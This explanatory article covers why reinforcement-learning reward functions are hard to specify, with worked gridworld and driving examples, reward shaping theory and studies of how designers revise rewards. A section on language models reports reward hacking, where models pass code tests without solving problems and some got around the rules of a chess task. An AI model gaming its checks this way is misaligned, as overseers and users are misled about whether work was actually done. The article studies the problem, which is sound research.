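# Why reward functions are hard to specify and keep changing, and how agents can learn without a fixed one

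## What is a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn high rewards. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each action the agent can take in each state it can be in. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, driving systems, game-playing programs and language models.

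What the agent learns therefore depends on a rule that somebody has to write. In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state a "reward hypothesis" that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that this hypothesis leaves aside the practical problem of designing the reward. The first version of a reward function often favours behaviour its designer didn't intend, and the designer has to change it.

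### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$ the agent observes the state $s_h$ (the facts about its situation that affect what can happen next) and picks an action $a_h$. It then receives the reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$, a number between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. The environment dynamics, $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$, are the probabilities that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to each possible next state $s'$. The agent does not know these probabilities at first and learns about them only by acting.

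A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may involve chance, and it may differ from one step to the next. The expected total reward of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1(s_1,a_1)+r_2(s_2,a_2)+\dots+r_H(s_H,a_H)\,\big],$$

an average over the chance in the dynamics and in the policy. The value function $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the same kind of sum taken from the middle of an episode: the reward that the policy can expect from step $h$ to the end if it stands in state $s$ at step $h$. With finitely many states, actions and steps there is always an optimal policy, whose value $V_h^{\star}(s)$ is the highest possible in every state and at every step. An agent with limited data cannot count on finding it exactly, so the theory sets a weaker target. A near-optimal policy is one whose expected total reward falls short of the best possible by no more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$:

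$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}\left[V_1^{\star}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi}(s_1)\right]\le \epsilon .$$

Many papers drop the fixed horizon and let the interaction continue indefinitely. They multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that the sum of rewards stays finite.

Language models fit the same scheme. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy is the model itself, and the reward is usually a single score given when the response is complete. The dynamics are trivial because appending a token to the text gives the next state with certainty (*Bellman Policy Optimization*, 2026). Unlike a robot, which has to discover both its dynamics and its reward, a model that only writes text has no dynamics to discover, but someone still has to supply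 its reward.

### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a toy environment that later researchers used to study how people design rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with fixed episodes, which has these rules.

The agent moves on a square grid of four by four or six by six cells, with walls that block some moves. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, eats, or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty. The agent is hungry at every step unless it ate on the step before. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The state consists of the agent's position,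 whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty.

The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Drinking does not count toward this goal directly, but without water the agent soon cannot eat. Under a good policy, the agent goes to the water and drinks when thirsty, and otherwise goes to the food and eats.

The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

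| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write the reward function as four numbers, [a, b, c, d], which may be negative. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] gives one point for each step without hunger, so its sum over an episode measures the goal directly, and a margin of $\epsilon = 2$ means two steps of avoidable hunger per episode. Since every episode has the same length, adding a constant to all four numbers or multiplying them by the same positive factor doesn't change which policy is best.

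### The dynamics and the reward are separate parts

The walls, the corners and the chance of thirst are dynamics, and the four numbers are reward. A designer can change the numbers without touching the rest. The same separation holds in general, and a formula makes it exact. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, write $\mu_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)$ for the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The expected total reward is then

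$$\sum_{s,a,h}\mu_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

The visit probabilities $\mu$ depend on the policy and the dynamics. The reward appears only as the weights by which the sum multiplies them.

In the gridworld, the reward ignores position, so a policy's expected total reward depends only on how many of the 200 steps it is expected to spend in each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. In an invented example, a policy that shuttles between food and water spends 60 steps hungry and thirsty, 100 hungry but not thirsty, 4 fed but thirsty, and 36 fed and not thirsty. With rewards listed in that order, it earns 40 under [0, 0, 1, 1]. A second policy, which walks to the water and stays there drinking, spends 20 steps hungry and thirsty and 180 hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0. If the designer changes the reward to [−1, 0.5, 0.5, 1], perhaps to encourage drinking, the shuttling policy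 earns −60 + 50 + 2 + 36 = 28 and the drinking policy earns −20 + 90 = 70. The ranking reverses although the environment is the same, and the new totals can be calculated without running either policy again.

For the discounted setting, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor representation $M^{\pi}(s,s^+)$, the expected discounted number of future visits to state $s^+$ when following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. If the reward $r$ depends only on the state, the policy's value at $s$ is $\sum_{s^+} M^{\pi}(s,s^+)\,r(s^+)$.

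Visit counts for one policy are enough to score that policy under every reward, but they do not reveal which policy is best under a new one. For that, as *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one needs the visits of the policy that is optimal for the new reward. Knowledge of the dynamics fills the gap. Let $Q_h^{\star}(s,a)$ be the best total that the agent can still expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The Bellman optimality equation splits it in two:

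$$Q_h^{\star}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{\star}(s'),\qquad V_h^{\star}(s)=\max_a Q_h^{\star}(s,a).$$

The calculation works backwards from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward because there are no later rewards to consider. An agent with a good estimate of $P$ can repeat the calculation with a new $r$ without taking any more steps in the environment.

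### The reward design problem

A Markov decision process defines the best behaviour for a reward function but, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observe, contains no information about where the reward function comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto had proposed a way to fill that hole. They start from an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments in which the agent should do well, and a fitness function $F$ that scores what the agent actually does. Each candidate $R$ leads the agent to behave in some way in each environment. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

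$$R^{\star}=\arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F\big(A(R,E)\big)\right],$$

where $A(R,E)$ stands for the result of letting agent $A$ learn under reward $R$ in environment $E$. Later papers call this the reward design problem. Singh and colleagues scored the agent's whole lifetime, early blunders included. More recent versions usually score the policy that comes out of training. So do Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, the account of a system in which a language model writes the reward code. In their version the designer can consult $F$ only by evaluating a policy, which means that trying out a candidate reward takes a training run.

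$R$ and $F$ can differ even when the designer makes no mistakes. Singh and colleagues showed this in the original gridworld, where the agent lived one continuous life of 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and many of them beat every reward that depended on hunger alone. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives a hungry agent 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty, although water adds nothing to fitness. The size of that penalty mattered a lot, because some other rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent ate too seldom. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, [0, 0, 1, 1], did very badly. The learning algorithm was probably part of the reason, since Booth and colleagues report that every algorithm they offered in their 200-step version could learn from that reward.

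Here the best reward differs from the fitness function because the *agent* is a limited learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the case in which the *designer* is limited and writes down a reward that misses part of what she wants. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward function she writes to stand in for that objective. In the gridworld the intended objective is known exactly, so it is easy to measure how far a proxy departs from it. Booth and colleagues concede that for many real tasks such a measure is itself hard to state.

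Designers often deliberately depart from the plain statement of the goal because a reward that states only the goal tends to be sparse. A sparse reward is zero at nearly every step, such as 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], an agent that begins hungry and acts at random receives only zeros, and so has nothing to learn from, until it happens to choose "eat" at the food while not thirsty. A dense reward gives informative numbers at most steps. Designers usually create one through reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps, such as quenching thirst, so that the agent learns faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, describes a trade-off in which shaping terms make a reward easier to optimise but may pull it away from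 the intent, while a faithful completion signal can be too rare for efficient learning.

### An argument in four steps

In the introduction to their 2020 paper, Jin and colleagues briefly argue for separating exploration from reward. The fuller version of the argument below adds a role for human judgement.

1. **Reward functions are hard to write.** Four numbers are enough to cause trouble: more than half of the 30 experts whom Booth and colleagues watched at work in the gridworld submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

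2. **So designers revise them.** They propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does and adjust the reward. Jin and colleagues describe rewards as "iteratively engineered" by trial and error.

3. **Each revision can cost new training.** An agent that starts afresh for every reward pays for its exploration every time, so that $k$ rewards in a row cost $k$ rounds of learning, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it. Old data may not help much, because an agent that pursues one reward mostly sees the places where that reward lies. In the gridworld of Singh and colleagues the trained agent went up and down the corridor between food and water, and its policy in the other half of the grid remained mostly random. How much this matters depends on the price of a step. In a fast simulator it may be small. Ridel and Cohen have robots, scientific experiments and personalised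 medicine in mind, where the reward may still be unknown or ill-defined while the data come in.

4. **So learn first what does not depend on the reward, and ask people about the rest.** The dynamics stay the same when the reward changes. Jin and colleagues devised an algorithm that explores with no reward at all and gathers enough data to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward that someone supplies later. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, added the human part. Their agent explores first, then picks out a small number of the situations it has met and asks a person whether the action in each was good or bad.

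## Why is it hard to write a reward function that says what is wanted?

The designer of a reward function has to express everything she cares about in one number per step. The gridworld has only one goal, but most real tasks have several, which may conflict.

### Many interests, one number

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many outcomes that matter in a car journey: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and then decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Passengers, taxi firms, regulators, pedestrians and residents would weigh them differently, and the right balance may vary by region. Knox and colleagues found no research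 on how to measure whether a reward function fits the interests of such a group. Official statistics don't solve this problem either, because a figure like miles per collision covers only distance and one kind of bad event.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, studies ten of them closely, and develops eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

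| Check | What to look for | Result or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, not for its results | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Order of preference | A drive that everyone thinks worse but that scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same | All 9 rewards tolerated far too much risk |
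| Loopholes | Bad habits that raise the score | No catastrophic case; one car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but scores nothing | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial and error | Numbers tuned until the agent behaves well | The reward may suit only the set-up used for tuning |
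| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount or episode | 1 of 10 papers gave them all |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, the crash had the higher total reward.

The third check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. Let $G$ be the total reward of a drive. There is some probability $p$ of arriving safely at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

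$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrives})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

Suppose a designer gives a car one point per kilometre, −50 for a collision and nothing for staying parked. On a 10 km trip, a safe arrival earns 10 and a crash halfway earns 5 − 50 = −45. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when $p$, the probability of arriving safely, is 45/55, or about 0.82. That is 4.5 safe trips for every crash, or one collision every 50 km. This reward function therefore favours driving for any car that crashes less than once every 50 km, even though the penalty for a collision is 50 times the reward for a kilometre.

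Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is not a fair standard. A designer might defend a mild crash penalty by arguing that a harsh one teaches an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves, as long as the final penalty reflects the risk she would accept.

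### People score moments, and the agent adds them up

Someone choosing the gridworld's four reward values is likely to rate how good each situation is. Being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and the other two lie in between. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts reasoned roughly this way. One expert submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which ranks the individual situations sensibly. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over 200 steps, so it can build up a high total by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 at each step for being hungry but not thirsty.

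An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns a reward of 0.5 per step. It can instead walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, then walk back and drink. Because it gets thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, a meal lasts ten steps on average, and on the last of them the agent is fed but already thirsty.

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out (hungry, not thirsty) | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
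| Eat (9 steps at 1.0, 1 step at 0.5) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Walk back (hungry and thirsty) | 3 × −0.05 = −0.15 | 9 × −0.05 = −0.45 |
| Drink | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for a completed trip | 11.35 in 17 steps | 14.05 in 29 steps |
| Average per step, completed trips only | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Average per step, all trips | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The last line includes trips on which the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food and has to turn back without eating. This happens on 27% of trips when the food is 3 steps away and on 61% when it is 9 steps away. Commuting scores above the water's 0.5 in the near layout and below it in the far one, even though the four numbers are the same in both.

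The reason is easier to see after subtracting 0.5 from each number, which doesn't change how policies rank. The reward becomes [−0.55, 0, 0, 0.5]. Standing at the water then earns nothing, a meal earns 4.5 on average at any distance, and each thirsty step on the way home subtracts 0.55. On this estimate, going for food earns more than staying at the water when the food is five steps away, but less when it is six steps away.

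The estimate leaves out discounting and the start and end of the episode, and it assumes that the agent is never thirsty just after a drink. Booth and colleagues computed the policies properly and found the same reversal. This reward is valid when food and water lie at adjacent corners and invalid when they lie at opposite ones, so a designer who tested it only with adjacent corners would see nothing wrong. The plain reward [0, 0, 1, 1] doesn't have this problem, because standing at the water earns zero and any meal earns more.

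### Hints that change the best policy

The expert's 0.5 for not being thirsty is a form of reward shaping, because it works as a hint about how to reach the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an older example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

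Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for every move, gains 3 for every move towards the goal, and gains 100 for reaching it. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than 100 points without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting another 3 points for each move away from the goal removes this incentive, because the same two moves then earn 2 − 4 = −2 points.

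Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer picks a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds only differences in potential to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent then loses on leaving a state whatever bonus it gained on entering it. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles, as course slides from Brown University (2024) explain. Under the new reward, the best achievable total $Q^{\star}(s,a)$ becomes $Q^{\star}(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a given state, the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. Ng and colleagues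 also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics therefore has no other safe form of bonus.

In the gridworld, a safe hint about water would add 0.5 to the reward when the agent quenches its thirst and subtract 0.5 when it becomes thirsty again. Drinking when not thirsty would add nothing, and over a whole episode the bonuses and penalties would cancel to within 0.5. The four-number format can't express this hint because it assigns rewards to states, not to changes of state.

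Finding a helpful potential is a separate problem. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, but that is what the agent is trying to learn, so designers use rough guesses, such as minus the distance to the goal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of value. A poor potential is therefore a poor initial estimate, which learning can correct, whereas an ordinary bonus stays in the reward permanently.

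Designers of driving rewards mostly used ordinary bonuses, rewarding the agent for staying near the centre of the lane, for overtaking, for not changing lanes, and in one case for steering straight at all times. It is easy to imagine situations in which each of these habits is dangerous. A correctly weighted fuel penalty may also discourage a useful burst of speed, but the designer really wants to save fuel, so the trade can leave her better off overall. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 shaped rewards closely, and none of the eight papers kept the shaping terms separate from the true reward or discussed any guarantee.

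### Stronger optimisation finds the gap

A flawed reward may do little harm while the agent is bad at maximising it. A weak agent in the far layout of the gridworld might never discover that standing at the water earns the most reward. Reward hacking, in which an agent scores high on the proxy reward but fails the intended objective, tends to appear when the agent gets better at searching for high-reward behaviour. When people set targets for other people, the same problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links reward hacking to the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for a worker whose actions she can only partly observe.

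Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of stronger agents directly. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators (road traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid), trained agents on them, and scored the results with a separate true reward. They varied the agents' strength mainly through the size of the neural network, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

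In one traffic task, the true reward was based on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a slip road into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. This let the many cars on the main road keep their speed, which raised the average but left the stopped car's passengers stuck. The smaller networks' results gave little warning of this change. Pan and colleagues call such sudden shifts phase transitions and found them in four of the nine cases. They also found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the environments, so a good correlation on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to maximise.

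The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, though one of the five is open to dispute. In the insulin task, the proxy measured a patient's medical risk, while Pan and colleagues based the true reward on what treatment costs a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which is a failure for that patient but perhaps not for a richer one. In the four cases where the true reward did not fall, the flawed proxy did no harm. In Riverraid, for instance, a proxy that rewarded survival and penalised shooting made the larger networks fly better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

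How good would a proxy have to be to rule out hacking altogether? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

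so that a move from one policy to the other improves the first total and worsens the second.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy of [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. A proxy of [1, 0, 0] is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen.

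Even the safe proxy fails once the robot may act at random. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives 0.5 for cleaning only the attic half the time and 0 for cleaning only the kitchen. The true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same total reward.

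Since expected totals are weighted sums of visit counts, the proof can treat each policy as a point in the space of those counts and each reward function as a direction in which its total rises. If two reward functions have different directions, then from any point that can move slightly in every direction, some small step raises one total and lowers the other. This also holds among nearly optimal policies, since they too have room to move in every direction. Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict because it shifts every policy's total by the same amount.

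Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies, but the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition, correcting the one from Skalse and colleagues.

The theorem is about what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only offending policy scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, a policy that training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better definition would separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the goal, and would set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. The theorem does show that a designer cannot rule out hacking just by making her proxy close to what she wants. She has to limit the policies or the optimisation, or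 check the trained policy before using it.

### Reward hacking in language models

When language models are trained to write code, the reward often comes from running tests, which a program can pass without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models in a small environment where this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, was possible. The models learned first from example solutions and then by reinforcement learning, and were then tested on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 0.03 before training to 0.38 afterward. Across the models, between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. These rates don't carry over to ordinary training because the environment made cheating easy, and part of the rise came from the example solutions. But reinforcement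 learning increased the rate in every model, and the cheating also appeared on problems outside the training environment.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks, which involved running code and handling files. R1-Zero, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, hacked its reward substantially more often. This is only one pair of models, but the result agrees with 2025 reports from outside evaluators. METR reported reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Palisade Research reported that o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 got around the rules in a chess task. The benchmark paper also cites 2025 experiments in which training on low-stakes hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

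### Tasks that no reward on states and actions can express

In the cases so far, the designer could in principle have written a better reward function. But some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found examples for each of three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent may take.

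Suppose a garden robot tends two flower beds and should water exactly one of them, no matter which. It earns $w_i$ for watering bed $i$ and $d_i$ for leaving it dry. The two good policies earn $w_1+d_2$ and $d_1+w_2$, and the two bad ones earn $w_1+w_2$ and $d_1+d_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the good policies cannot both earn more than both bad ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an abstract version of this ranking and shows that a reward machine, which adds a small memory of past events to the reward, can express it.

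Abel and colleagues give a milder example in which the robot may skip watering either bed but not both, so three policies are acceptable and one is bad. If skipping the first bed is optimal and skipping the second is optimal, then skipping both is optimal too. This problem arises when all three acceptable policies must score exactly the same. If they only have to score above the bad one, the designer can give slightly more reward for watering a bed than for skipping it.

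In practice this limit probably matters less than the other difficulties. A designer who has one particular behaviour in mind can always write a reward that makes it optimal. She can usually solve the garden problem by letting the state record which bed the robot has already watered, though this makes the state space larger. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that, for a given task and environment, either find a suitable reward function or show that none exists, but the designer must first specify the task as a set or ranking of behaviours.

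### Where a simple reward is enough

Many tasks have a result that a program can check, such as a won game, a correct number or a proof that compiles. For these tasks, the designer can use a sparse reward for success and leave out the weights and hints that cause much of the trouble. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards that experts had written for the gridworld, the plain count of steps without hunger did best for two of the four learning algorithms. The largest success of this approach is in language models. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became a standard part of their training after late 2024.

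*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) adds that many researchers never face this problem because they work on benchmarks that come with a reward function. People face it when they apply reinforcement learning to a task of their own. A checker helps there only to the extent that it tests what the designer wants, and the coding results show how a model can exploit whatever the checker doesn't test.

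Another objection is that writing a reward may be no harder than stating a goal in some other way. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with fifteen participants, most of them new to AI. They watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They described the behaviour in each video both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of points for taking an action while some fact is true.

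Participants got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. Participants often included facts in their goals that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", which made the goals impossible to reach. When new videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, five further participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In a third version, with 15 participants and only the suitcase task, both figures were 67%. People still preferred goals by a wide margin. Rewards took them about 80% longer to write and felt more demanding, scoring 12.7 on a 20-point workload scale, compared with 9.4 for goals.

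So rewards may not be worse than goals for ordinary people giving instructions, at least in small tasks with six or seven facts and no randomness. But even in those tasks, more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong. The study also counted a reward as correct if it produced the behaviour shown in the video, in the same environment. The gridworld reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] would pass that test in the near layout, but would keep the agent at the water if someone moved the food to the opposite corner.

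## How often are reward functions revised, and does automation end the revising?

Designers usually discover such failures through repeated trial and error, a process called iterative reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives its nickname as "graduate student descent". Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% reported using trial and error for their most recent reward function.

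The same is true of driving research. Knox and colleagues corresponded with the researchers whose papers they reviewed, and eight teams described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or changed the terms until the trained policy satisfied them. These samples of researchers are small and don't show how many revisions a typical project needs. The closest thing to a count comes from an experiment in which Booth and colleagues watched people design a reward from start to finish.

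### Thirty experts with an hour each

The participants came from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train the best possible agent for the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, and could choose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. They had to train at least three agents but could use the same reward function for all three, so revising it was optional.

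Twenty-eight of the 30 participants (93%) tried at least two reward functions, and the average was 4.1. All but one shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms did not need it. Half of the participants named a specific fault before at least one of their changes. One noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would apply every time the agent walked back to the water. Others chose some of the numbers in their reward functions by intuition.

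The final rewards were often still wrong. To check them, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each one, ran it for 100 episodes, and compared its steps without hunger ("fed steps" from here on) with those of the best policy for the plain count. With food and water at adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but at opposite corners only 14 did (47%). Some of these failures may be due to which layouts participants happened to see. The gridworld drew new corners for every agent, and four of the 12 possible placements put food and water opposite each other, so a participant who trained only three agents had roughly a 30% chance of never seeing an opposite-corner layout.

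### A reward tuned to one learner

Participants who already had a working reward typically kept editing it, and some ended up with one that worked with fewer algorithms. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using standard versions of three neural-network algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if, with at least one of the three algorithms, agents trained on an earlier reward by the same person spent at least 20,000 more steps fed over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four more per episode. By this measure, 15 of the 22 submitted rewards (68%) were overfitted.

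One participant dropped the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the dropped reward gave about 28 fed steps per training episode and the submitted one gave 0.2. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the dropped one, so the larger numbers probably caused much of the decline. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect how a neural network learns. The larger numbers may have worked well with the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, but the test didn't use those, so it measures how well a reward carries over from one learner to another.

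Booth and colleagues measured the same thing on a larger scale without human participants. They tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the gridworld's four rewards and dropped the combinations that plainly favour staying at the water, leaving 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values and updates it after every step. Then they ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent fed over the 2,000 episodes of training, changed one setting of the algorithm, and ranked them again.

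To compare two rankings they used Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving aside a correction for ties, it is

$$\tau=\frac{(\text{pairs in the same order})-(\text{pairs in opposite order})}{\text{all pairs}},$$

so identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
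| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A value of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it also beats it at 0.8 in only 53 or 54 cases out of 100. Booth and colleagues repeated each of these runs 1,000 times, and the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 12,600 fed steps out of 400,000 at 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8. They compared algorithms using only the participants' 107 rewards, because the neural-network algorithms took 3 to 11 minutes to train each agent. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] showed the most extreme difference, with 232,055 fed steps under DDQN and 107 under A2C. When they repeated that test with 30 agents per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large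 gap.

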